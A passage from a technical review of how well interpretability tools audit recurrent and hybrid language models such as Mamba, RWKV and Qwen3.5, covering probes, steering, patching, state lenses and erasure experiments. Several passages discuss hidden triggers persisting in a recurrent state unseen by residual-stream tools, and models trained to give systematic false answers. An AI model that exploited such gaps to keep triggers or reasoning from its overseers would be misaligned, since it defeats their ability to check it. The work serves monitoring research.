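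Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the shallowest circuit may be nothing like the computation a model performs, and they suggest that decision-makers might consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable. Mamba would still have a low depth under this restriction, because developers run the scan when they train such models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a readable node gives a snapshot and may leave out the reasoning. Their example is a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, an observer can read both and still not know why the answer changed. Both they and Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless count drafts made up only of tokens as readable, so a model that carries nothing else between drafts gets a low depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, however, most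 recent text diffusion models carry vectors between drafts, either alongside the tokens or in place of them, and this makes the models substantially deeper.

Opaque serial depth is most useful for detecting large architectural changes. Differences in how gates are defined are unlikely to explain a thousandfold increase, but a 50 per cent difference between two transformers may mean nothing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests roughly this use. It asks companies to publish how they would identify architectures that allow much more latent reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline.

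A low depth addresses only half of the original worry about recurrent state. It limits how long a chain of reasoning a Mamba model can carry out between readable tokens, but it places no comparable limit on what the model remembers. Remembering takes hardly any depth. The tiny Mamba model that recalled a symbol across a million tokens needed only two layers. A model could likewise keep a trigger phrase from early in a conversation in its state and act on it much later, with little hidden reasoning. An investigator has to examine the state itself to find out whether it holds something like that.

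## Mamba and RWKV under interpretability tools built for transformers

Researchers built most interpretability tools for transformers. If those tools failed on other architectures, a developer that switched to a recurrent design would lose them just when it had a new kind of memory to inspect. Both designs have a residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and then adds its output to, so a tool that needs only this vector can be applied to either. But the recurrent state is inside the layers, and a tool can work well on the residual stream without revealing what the state holds.

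Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran an early systematic test. They tried three tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent models, whose state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5. The AAAI conference published the work in its alignment track in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

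### Steering with averaged differences

Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To compute the vector, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question, for example whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. One prompt ends with the answer that shows a given behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. If $r_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, read at the answer letter, the steering vector is

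$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[r_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[r_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

They then added this vector, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, while the model answered new questions, and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed. The questions covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

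The researchers compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pre-trained on the same text, and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers of all four models. At the best layer, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination). It hardly changed sycophancy or refusal in either of these two models. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily, since stronger steering of Llama 2 did not always produce a stronger effect. The researchers had expected a compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, but these results do not support that.

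Paulo and colleagues also computed the same difference from the recurrent state, and found that adding it to the state steered both Mamba and RWKV. Using both vectors together changed behaviour slightly more than the residual vector alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. In the survival instinct tests, the combination slightly weakened Mamba's response. They give no overall figure for the gain. They suggest that the effects overlap because steering the residual stream already alters the state.

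State steering did have a practical advantage in RWKV-v5: adding the vector once, just before the reply, was enough because the state carried the edit forward. Steering free text through the residual stream requires adding the vector at every new token. A vector computed from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", made the model tell a story in French about dogs. The evidence is a handful of sample stories without success rates, but it suggests that an instruction can persist as a fairly simple direction in the state.

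### Reading predictions layer by layer

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens first corrects for the fact that earlier layers use somewhat different coordinates. It applies a trained linear map and offset for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(r_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell r_\ell + b_\ell)$$

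Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the decoded prediction resembles the model's final one. (This $A_\ell$ has nothing to do with Mamba's retention factor.)

Paulo and colleagues trained such lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for RWKV-v4 3B. They compared these with Pythia, a transformer trained on the same text. They scored each layer by perplexity, which is lower when the lens gives the actual next token a higher probability. The tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. Mamba's early layers scored worse than those of the other models because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce predictions, so the lens mostly decodes the current input token at those layers. A transformer with shared matrices should have the same problem.

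The tuned lens lets an auditor see a prediction form inside a recurrent model, much as in a transformer. But it decodes only the next-token prediction, so it can't be expected to show a trigger phrase that is held in the state but has no bearing on the next token.

### Correct knowledge behind a false answer

The experiment closest to an audit used a test with "quirky" models that Mallen and Belrose had designed for transformers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on each of eleven yes-or-no tasks. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers then trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. This imitates the situation of an overseer who can check only the easy cases and wants to know whether a model is giving false answers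 to the hard ones.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a separate test, they fitted an anomaly detector to the combined probe outputs from all layers on easy Alice questions, so that it would flag unusual patterns. They then tested whether it could distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions.

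| Probing method | Truth probe, Mamba | Truth probe, BTLM | Anomaly detector, Mamba | Anomaly detector, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
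| Contrastive clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

(Two entries follow the paper's task-by-task scores, which disagree with its summary table. The summary gives 0.52 for BTLM's probe on contrast pairs and 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly detector with linear discriminant analysis.)

On average, the truth probes did slightly better on Mamba and the anomaly detectors did slightly better on the transformer, BTLM. These results come from only one pair of models, so neither gap is strong evidence about architecture. Scores also varied widely between tasks. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on Mamba for judging sentiment but about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring, where it did little better on BTLM. An auditor who relied on the average would overestimate how well such a probe works on arithmetic.

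All these probes read the residual stream. Only the steering experiment, one of three, involved the recurrent state, and the paper left extracting knowledge from that state to future work. The results therefore show that some of an auditor's tools remain useful when the architecture changes. Other experiments were needed to test whether a compact state makes auditing easier.

### Following a fact through the model

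The probes show that information is present, and activation patching tests what the model does with it. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied patching to facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. They ran the prompt on Mamba-2.8B and saved the activations, ran it again with Pelé in Jordan's place, and then repeated the Pelé run while copying in one saved activation. The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that the copy restores:

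$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

Across 400 facts, the effect was concentrated at the last token of the subject's name in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, as it is in transformers. The output of Mamba's state-space component mattered mostly at the end of the prompt, as attention does in a transformer. Transformers also have feed-forward blocks that matter mainly at the subject's name, but Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba that specialises there. They could still overwrite individual facts by changing a single weight matrix in any of a range of early and middle layers.

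One tool transferred less well. In a transformer, an experimenter can cut the link between two tokens in one layer by setting an attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues could not do this cleanly in Mamba, where each layer also contains a convolution and a nonlinear step, so they blocked everything a token passes on to all later tokens. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, got around the difficulty by using the linearity of the state update. Applying the update repeatedly from a state of zero gives

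$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s\,x_s$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of token $s$ to the layer's output at token $t$, and deleting a term removes that contribution.

This formula also undoes some of the mixing that makes a recurrent state hard to audit. In the earlier example, a state starts at 8, passes through two tokens and ends at 3. The starting value contributes 0.125 × 8 = 1, the first token 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the second token 1. Calculating this split requires replaying the text and recording the gates, because the final value alone doesn't determine it. A replay therefore recovers much of the token-by-token record that a transformer's cache provides. As with attention, the record covers only one layer at a time, because the inputs from lower layers already blend several tokens.

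Endy and colleagues tested 672 facts that all their models got right. Cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2. They also sorted Mamba's channels by how slowly they lose information. Cutting these links only in the slowest third had about the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them only in the fastest third had almost no effect. An auditor looking for information that lasts could therefore start with the slowest channels.

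Another of their results shows that interventions can be hard to interpret. In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers pushed the probability of the right answer close to 1, whatever it had been before. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

### Better scores from scaling a bottleneck

Whether an improvement shows understanding is also the main question about Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* use interpretability tools to raise the scores of state-space models. They found their targets in Mamba-130M, a small model with 24 layers, as follows:

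1. They split the model's weights into many small parts and estimated how each layer's work spreads over them. The spread, measured as entropy, peaked at 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.04 in layers 0 to 18 and 0.92 in layer 21. Removing layer 20 also changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbour. They concluded that information squeezes through a bottleneck there.
2. Within layer 20, they looked for activation subspaces that vary strongly with Mamba's step size, the quantity that sets how much new input enters the state. Of 768 subspaces, 668 qualified.
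3. They set each of these to zero in turn. For 435 of them, the accuracy of next-token prediction fell by at least 2 per cent. For another 155, it changed by less than that in either direction.
4. They multiplied the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2, having chosen these factors by trying values between 0.1 and 100 on general text.

They repeated the procedure on other models, then kept the settings fixed across six benchmarks, including question answering, instruction following and long texts. Scores rose by 8.27 per cent on average. The abstract published by ICML gives this average for five models, but the full paper gives it for seven.

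The method scales 590 of 768 subspaces, or 77 per cent, which is more than the term "bottleneck" suggests. The paper reports Mamba's biggest gain on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but this is hard to reconcile with its comparison of steering targets, which shows 72.5 per cent on IFEval both with the chosen steering and without any. The benefit may also be smaller in larger models. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, the average rose from 72.6 to 78.3 per cent for the 130-million-parameter model but only from 85.1 to 86.8 per cent for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

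Even a large and consistent gain would not show that anyone can audit the model better, because a search over multipliers can find one that raises accuracy without revealing what the multiplied numbers represent. Monitorability in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense requires a condition to check. In the quirky-model experiment, the condition was whether the correct answer is yes when the model has learned to give the wrong one. Sunku Mohan and colleagues did not set such a condition. To make their finding relevant to auditing, someone could train a hidden trigger into a model and test whether readings from layer 20 reveal it on texts the auditor has not seen. The scaling also changes the model, so an audit of the original would not automatically cover the scaled version.

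### Tools that read the state itself

Other tools work on the state directly. The strongest evidence that the state is worth reading comes from *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026). Wang and Reid measured how a small change in the state at each layer affects the model's final activations, averaged this over 1,000 short passages, and used the average to translate states into words. They call the tool a Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such sensitivities. They then gave the models problems that require an unstated intermediate concept and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept among all words in the vocabulary.

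On Mamba-2, the lens on the state did better than the same kind of lens on the residual stream in all six families of tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual stream lens 0.460 for order of operations in arithmetic. For typo correction, they scored 0.706 and 0.303. In poetry, where the concept is a planned word, both lenses did poorly, scoring 0.101 and 0.029. Combining the two readings usually improved the results further.

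In one example, the prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer, the state lens ranks "Seattle", a word that never appears in the prompt, first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", and returns only at the end. An auditor who checked only the residual stream during that phrase would have missed it.

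In another example, Mamba-2 correctly answered 5 when asked about the month whose birthstone is emerald, but "May" never entered the state lens's top 100. The lens can therefore miss a concept that the model uses, which matters most to an auditor who wants to show that a state contains no trigger.

Edits to the state had mixed results. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in both the state and the residual stream, and with their best method the new concept became one of Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. Making the model reason from the new concept was much harder. Replacing Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language should change the answer to Spanish, but the models often just named the inserted concept. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced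 this to none. This is partly because the models are weak. Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 questions correctly without any edit. The experiments also used short prompts, so they don't show how well the lens works after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed reading. This network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. They have trained many for transformers, but fewer are available for recurrent models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a public dictionary for a small Pythia model and a custom one for Mamba-130M, because no robust public one was available. Both dictionaries cover only the residual stream.

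*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) presents dictionaries for what a recurrent model writes into its state. Gated DeltaNet writes the product of a key and a value at each token, so Young gave the dictionary entries the same form. Young then replaced one of the model's own writes with a dictionary entry and let the model continue. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid from Alibaba, this changed the output less than deleting the write did. The same was true at 88.1 per cent of positions in a small Mamba-2 model.

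Young also derived a formula for how much a write will later raise the score of a given word. It multiplies three quantities: the share of the write that survives the gates, the match between the write's key and the later query, and the match between the write's value and the word's output vector. For eight dictionary entries in the small Qwen model, the formula predicted the measured effects with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. An auditor could use a formula like this to estimate whether something in the state is likely to matter later.

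However, neither the dictionary nor the formula held up on the one larger model he put through the same tests. On Qwen3.5-4B, the dictionary entries beat deletion at only 48 per cent of positions, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the small model. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries match anything the model uses. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also reproduced fewer than 1 per cent of its entries, so auditors can't yet compile a stable list of what each entry means.

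### Is a small state easier to read?

The argument for a compact state is that it holds everything a recurrent layer carries forward in one place. Because its size is fixed, an experimenter can apply the same tool at token 100 and token 100,000. They can also save the whole state, copy it into another run, or change it once and see the effect persist. The Seattle example suggests that the state can also hold readable concepts that are missing from the residual stream.

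Mamba's state is smaller than a transformer's cache for a long context, but much larger than the residual stream at one token. In Mamba-2.8B, one layer's state has 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers, while the residual stream at one token has 2,560. A linear probe on the state therefore has 32 times as many weights to fit and can more easily overfit when there are few labelled examples.

The larger problem is that many facts share the same numbers. Suppose that a linear-attention layer stores the value $v_1$ under the key $k_1$ and $v_2$ under $k_2$, and that the keys have length one and a dot product of 0.6. Looking up the first key returns

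$$S k_1 = (v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top)\,k_1 = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

The reading for one entry contains more than half of the other. A model can learn to tolerate this, but an auditor may mistake the part left over from the other entry for a real entry, and there are more overlaps as the text gets longer. A replay helps by showing which token contributed what, but it requires the transcript and the gate history, so the auditor's task is no longer as simple as inspecting one small object.

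Sunku Mohan and colleagues found that disturbing the step-sensitive subspaces in Mamba raised perplexity on all nine kinds of fact they tested, by between 46 and 475 per cent. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because those subspaces made up 87 per cent of the total in layer 20, and disturbing that much of a layer would probably damage most kinds of recall however the model stores its facts.

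The evidence so far suggests that the compact state is worth examining in addition to the residual stream. A positive reading can give an auditor information that the residual stream does not, especially if an edit confirms that the model uses that information. A negative reading is much weaker evidence, because facts overlap in the state and even the best available lens can miss a concept that the model used to reach a correct answer.

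### Hybrids divide the memory

Hybrid models carry information forward in both a recurrent state and the attention layers' key-value cache, so an auditor has to inspect both. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) lists 18 recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the attention cache and the recurrent state each contribute. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which combines attention with Mamba, a context to read, then reset either the cache or the state and asked a question. When looking up exact items, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy with the cache alone and got none right with the state alone. When following instructions about which language to answer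 in, they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy with the state alone and about 1 per cent with the cache alone.

Resetting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could by itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

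In one of their smaller tests, after reading "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could correctly name French as the requested language, but did so in English. The cache held a record of the instruction, and the state determined whether the model followed it. An auditor who examines only the attention layers, where most existing tools apply, could find the instruction and still be wrong about what the model will do. The tests used small models and simple tasks, so whether more complex dispositions, such as a plan to deceive, would also depend on the state is uncertain.

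Other studies also find that exact recall depends on attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that removing attention from two other hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, reduced retrieval to zero, while keeping just 15 per cent of the attention heads left it almost intact. In *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), removing attention from Qwen3.5 hurts retrieval more than removing the recurrent layers does, but the reverse is true for predicting ordinary text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that recurrent layers also contribute to recall, by helping to build the query that the attention layers search with. Removing attention would stop retrieval whether or not they do, so the removal experiments can't test this claim.

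The state of a hybrid can also misrepresent what the model has read. Afendulev and colleagues showed hybrid models a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" and asked whether "sleep" was on it. The models correctly answered no when they had only the cache, but often answered yes when they had only the state. They made the same mistake with "sunlight" after a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state had kept the theme of the list and parts of its words, but not a record of which words had appeared.

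An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the list. No such list exists for most of what a state might hold, such as an intention or a half-finished inference, so researchers need artificial tasks with a correct state known in advance to measure how accurate their readings are.

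## Tasks where the correct internal state is known

Researchers who write the rule for an artificial task know which value a correct solution must be tracking at every token. This value is the task state, which a model may or may not store in its recurrent state. Auditors can easily confuse the claim that a probe can decode a property from a model's activations with the claim that the model uses that property to produce its answer. Knowing the task state lets researchers separate the two claims.

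### Parity, brackets and permutations

In the parity task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each token whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the task state changes as follows:

| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Task state | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
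| As a sign, $s_t$ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The model has to carry only one bit, but it can't skip a token, because changing the first 1 to a 0 would reverse every later answer. A linear recurrent layer could keep the bit in a single number that starts at +1 and follows the rule

$$s_t = a_t\,s_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = -1 \text{ for a 1}, \quad a_t = +1 \text{ for a 0}$$

Mamba can't apply this rule because its retention factor is always positive, so it can shrink a number but never flip its sign. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Khullar and colleagues) concludes that a layer needs a factor that depends on the token and can be negative. Mamba can still learn a substitute that works at the lengths it was trained on. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a four-layer Mamba on strings of 40 tokens, and at 120 tokens it got 77 per cent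 right, where guessing gives 50. An LSTM, an older recurrent network with a nonlinear update, got 100 per cent at that length.

Bracket matching uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets such as ([ ]). To know which bracket may close next, a model has to remember every open bracket in order. Jiang's main version requires only the nesting depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, up to 10. For example, ([ and [( both have depth 2, although they need different closing brackets.

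The third task, S3, is named after the group of six possible orderings of three objects. Each token either swaps the first two objects or moves the last one to the front, and the model must report the current ordering. Unlike in parity, the order of the tokens matters. Starting from ABC, a swap followed by a move gives BAC and then CBA, while a move followed by a swap gives CAB and then ACB.

### Keeping the probe from doing the work

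A powerful probe could solve the task itself. If a model only stored the bits of a string, a neural network trained as a probe might learn to compute their parity, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had computed it. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise.

A linear probe is safer because it can only compute a weighted sum. No threshold on a weighted sum of two raw bits can separate even from odd parity, because 00 and 11 would have to score on one side and 01 and 10 on the other, yet both pairs have the same total score. If a linear probe reads parity, the model must have computed part of it. Reading bracket depth is weaker evidence that the model tracks depth itself, because a linear probe can subtract a count of closing brackets from a count of opening brackets, and the model may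 keep those counts for other reasons.

Experimenters can also train the same kind of probe on random labels, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls a control task. A good score on random labels would mean that the probe is memorising. Jiang shuffled the labels between sequences, and the control probes did no better than guessing from the token's position, with accuracies of about 50 per cent on parity, 24 per cent on depth and 18 per cent on S3. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers where the task state had become readable.

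### Three tests of one model

Jiang also fine-tuned the pretrained models Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer, on the tasks, with four random seeds per model. All the probes and interventions act on the residual stream, so they show what Mamba's layers pass to later layers but don't examine the recurrent state itself.

Even saving the right vector requires care when moving a tool from one architecture to another. Mamba's code returns a layer's output and the running residual separately, and their sum is the residual stream after that layer. An auditor who saves only the running residual gets the stream from one layer too early. For layers near the start or end of the model, the resulting error is over 90 per cent of the size of the correct vector.

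Probes on the last of Mamba-130M's 24 layers decode parity with 97.9 per cent accuracy, depth with 99.0 per cent and the S3 ordering with 78.7 per cent. From these results alone, an auditor would conclude that the model tracks the task state and probably relies on it.

The usual next step is to remove what the probe found. If $h$ is the activation vector and $\hat w$ the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the intervention is

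$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Removing this direction at the last layer reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy by 0.02 per cent on parity, 0.67 per cent on depth and 0.06 per cent on S3. The auditor would now conclude that the model does not use the property.

Activation patching suggests the opposite. Jiang paired sequences with different correct answers at a middle position, then copied the activation vector at that position from the clean run into the corrupted one. At the second-to-last layer, this closed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the two runs in the right answer's score on parity, and 98.4 per cent on depth. (At the last layer, it closes the whole gap by construction, because only the output step follows.) From this, the auditor would conclude that the second-to-last layer almost completely determines the answer.

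The last two tests give different results because patching replaces all 768 numbers at the position, whereas the removal deletes one component and leaves any other copy of the information in place. Jiang illustrates this with a model that stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe that reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. The model's accuracy doesn't change if its later layers use the second number, but it collapses if they use the first, even though the information is still there. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the model needs the information.

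In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the removal could still recover the information. In the four-layer Mamba, the original probe was 98.7 per cent accurate on parity before the removal, and the new probe was 98.8 per cent accurate after it. Pretrained Mamba had a further problem on parity, because its activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction hardly changed them.

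Patching is also limited, because it transplants the whole vector at that position, including features unrelated to parity, with only one layer left to run. The result shows that the vector is nearly sufficient to determine the answer, but not which feature in it is responsible.

### Erasing the copies

A better way to test whether the model needs this information is to remove the copies one by one. The experimenter fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all the collected directions from the running model then shows whether it can still do the task without them. Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions as a control, because deleting many directions can damage any model. The losses below are fractions of above-chance accuracy, with at most 256 directions deleted.

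| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | New probe afterwards | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, parity | 98.0% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 98.1% | 53.8% | 71.3% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M, depth | 98.7% | 49.2% | 71.3% | 10.3% |
| Pythia-160M, depth | 98.5% | 42.0% | 91.8% | 41.8% |

On parity, removing one direction barely reduced Mamba's performance, while erasure eliminated most of it, so the near-zero result came from the method. The same was true of the four-layer models. Removing one direction reduced their performance by at most 4.9 per cent on parity and S3, while erasure reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

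These figures are imprecise. On parity, the standard deviation of the loss across the four seeds is 19 percentage points for Mamba and 35 for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit, and 256 directions make up a third of the layer. The random deletions matched the number of directions but not necessarily how much the activations vary along them, so some of the difference could come from the erasure removing directions with more variation. The depth result for Pythia is the weakest, because random deletion alone caused a 42 per cent loss.

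One four-layer Mamba run doesn't fit the pattern. With 23 directions deleted from its last layer, a new probe predicted parity with 51.4 per cent accuracy, close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, which this kind of erasure can leave intact.

The layer where probes are most accurate is also not always the layer where interventions have the most effect. Probes for bracket depth did best at Mamba-130M's last layer, but removing a single direction reduced performance most four layers earlier, by 46 per cent. In Pythia-160M, removal also did the most damage four layers before the layer where probes did best. An auditor who picks a layer by probe accuracy and intervenes only there could miss the layer where the model is most sensitive.

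What a model is trained to predict can also affect what a probe finds in its internal state. Jiang trained some four-layer models to report the type of the innermost open bracket and others to report only the depth, all on the same strings. At the third layer, a probe for bracket type scored 80 per cent on the Mamba models trained to report type and 50 per cent (chance) on those trained to report depth. This difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Small models may discard information that their training doesn't reward, but an auditor can't count on larger ones doing so.

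### Whether reward teaches the state

Jiang's models received the correct answer at every token during training, but agents often learn from a reward that arrives only at the end of a task, and they may earn it through a shortcut. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether reward alone makes an agent track a hidden state.

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a rule for how each symbol changes the state. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the next symbol; otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity version, the agent earns the reward if the total number of 1s is even.

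Because the rule is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and $c$ the probability that the agent controls a step. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before that,

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over random symbols. For parity with one step left, an agent that controls the step can always succeed, and a random symbol succeeds half the time. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The value stays at 0.75 with more steps left, because both states are then worth the same. Random play succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 / 0.75, or 67 per cent of the optimum. To reach the optimum, the agent has to know the parity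 when it chooses the last symbol.

The main experiments used GRUs, small recurrent networks with a nonlinear update. A linear probe tried to read the true state from the network while it played. Allchin guarded against misleading scores in several ways:

- Control tasks tested whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels.
- A neural-network probe tested whether the linear one had missed a more complicated encoding.
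- Episodes of random play tested whether the agent had made the probe's job easier by staying in a few states.
- Training the same kind of network directly on the correct states showed that it could represent them almost perfectly, so a low score for a reward-trained agent reflected what it had learned rather than a lack of capacity.

Agents trained with A2C, a weak training algorithm, earned 66 per cent of the optimal reward on parity, no better than random play, and the probe beat its baseline by only one or two percentage points. Training five times as long didn't help. PPO, a stronger algorithm, raised the reward to about 80 per cent and the probe's margin to between 13 and 20 points.

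Allchin then generated 153 new automata. In 103 of them, as in parity, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to retain information from the whole sequence. Agents failed the state probe on 86 of these and on 20 of the other 50. One possible reason is that a single random symbol late in a parity episode makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about the agent's earlier choices. With a neural-network probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained.

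Most agents that failed the probe also earned little, and only 2 of the 106 reached 85 per cent of the optimum. Agents here therefore rarely performed well without the state, which is the case a behavioural test would miss. Probes were more useful for explaining poor performance, because they separated two kinds of failure that could not be distinguished from the rewards alone. On one task, the agent earned 41 per cent of the optimum although the probe read the state well, which Allchin calls a planning gap. On another, which used a product-barcode checksum, the agent also did badly but the probe was near chance, a perception gap.

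Decoding the state didn't show whether the agents used it, so Allchin edited the activations along the decoded direction, on a related task with a planning gap, and checked whether the agent's choice changed according to the automaton's rule. Across five seeds, it did so in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. For two of the seeds, the edits along the decoded direction did no better than random ones. Given Jiang's results, those two agents may still have used the state, since an edit to one direction can miss other copies of it.

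### The same test on a language model

Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These are transformers, so the test concerns their activations rather than a recurrent state. Each step looked like the output of a software tool, with arbitrary words as symbols, and the prompt did not reveal the rule. The model had to answer with one action token and no chain of thought, so it could not store the state in written reasoning.

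The pretrained models already held part of the state. In one task, the symbols spell out a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by 5. With 8 symbols, a probe on the pretrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 61 per cent, where chance is 20 per cent. With 24 symbols, it scored close to chance. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that were fine-tuned to predict the state directly showed the same decline with length, and increasing model size did little to prevent it.

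On the 8-symbol version, Allchin ran PPO for 300 rounds with three seeds. The probe then beat chance by 30 to 43 points, about the same as before training, so training had neither created nor removed the state. But the reward had not improved, so the result is weak evidence about how successful reward training would affect the state. Allchin presents the language-model work only as a feasibility check.

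A further experiment produced more learning, though it didn't last. The task used remainders after division by 7, and the agent controlled 80 per cent of the steps. Five of six runs came close to the best possible reward, but four of those then collapsed below random play and the fifth fell back to a middling level. In one collapsed model, which earned 6 per cent of the optimum, a probe still recovered the state with 78 per cent accuracy, where chance is at most 20. Bad behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the relevant knowledge. Probe accuracy was 87 per cent before training, so an auditor should compare a trained model's score with that earlier score as well as with chance.

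### When nobody knows the correct state

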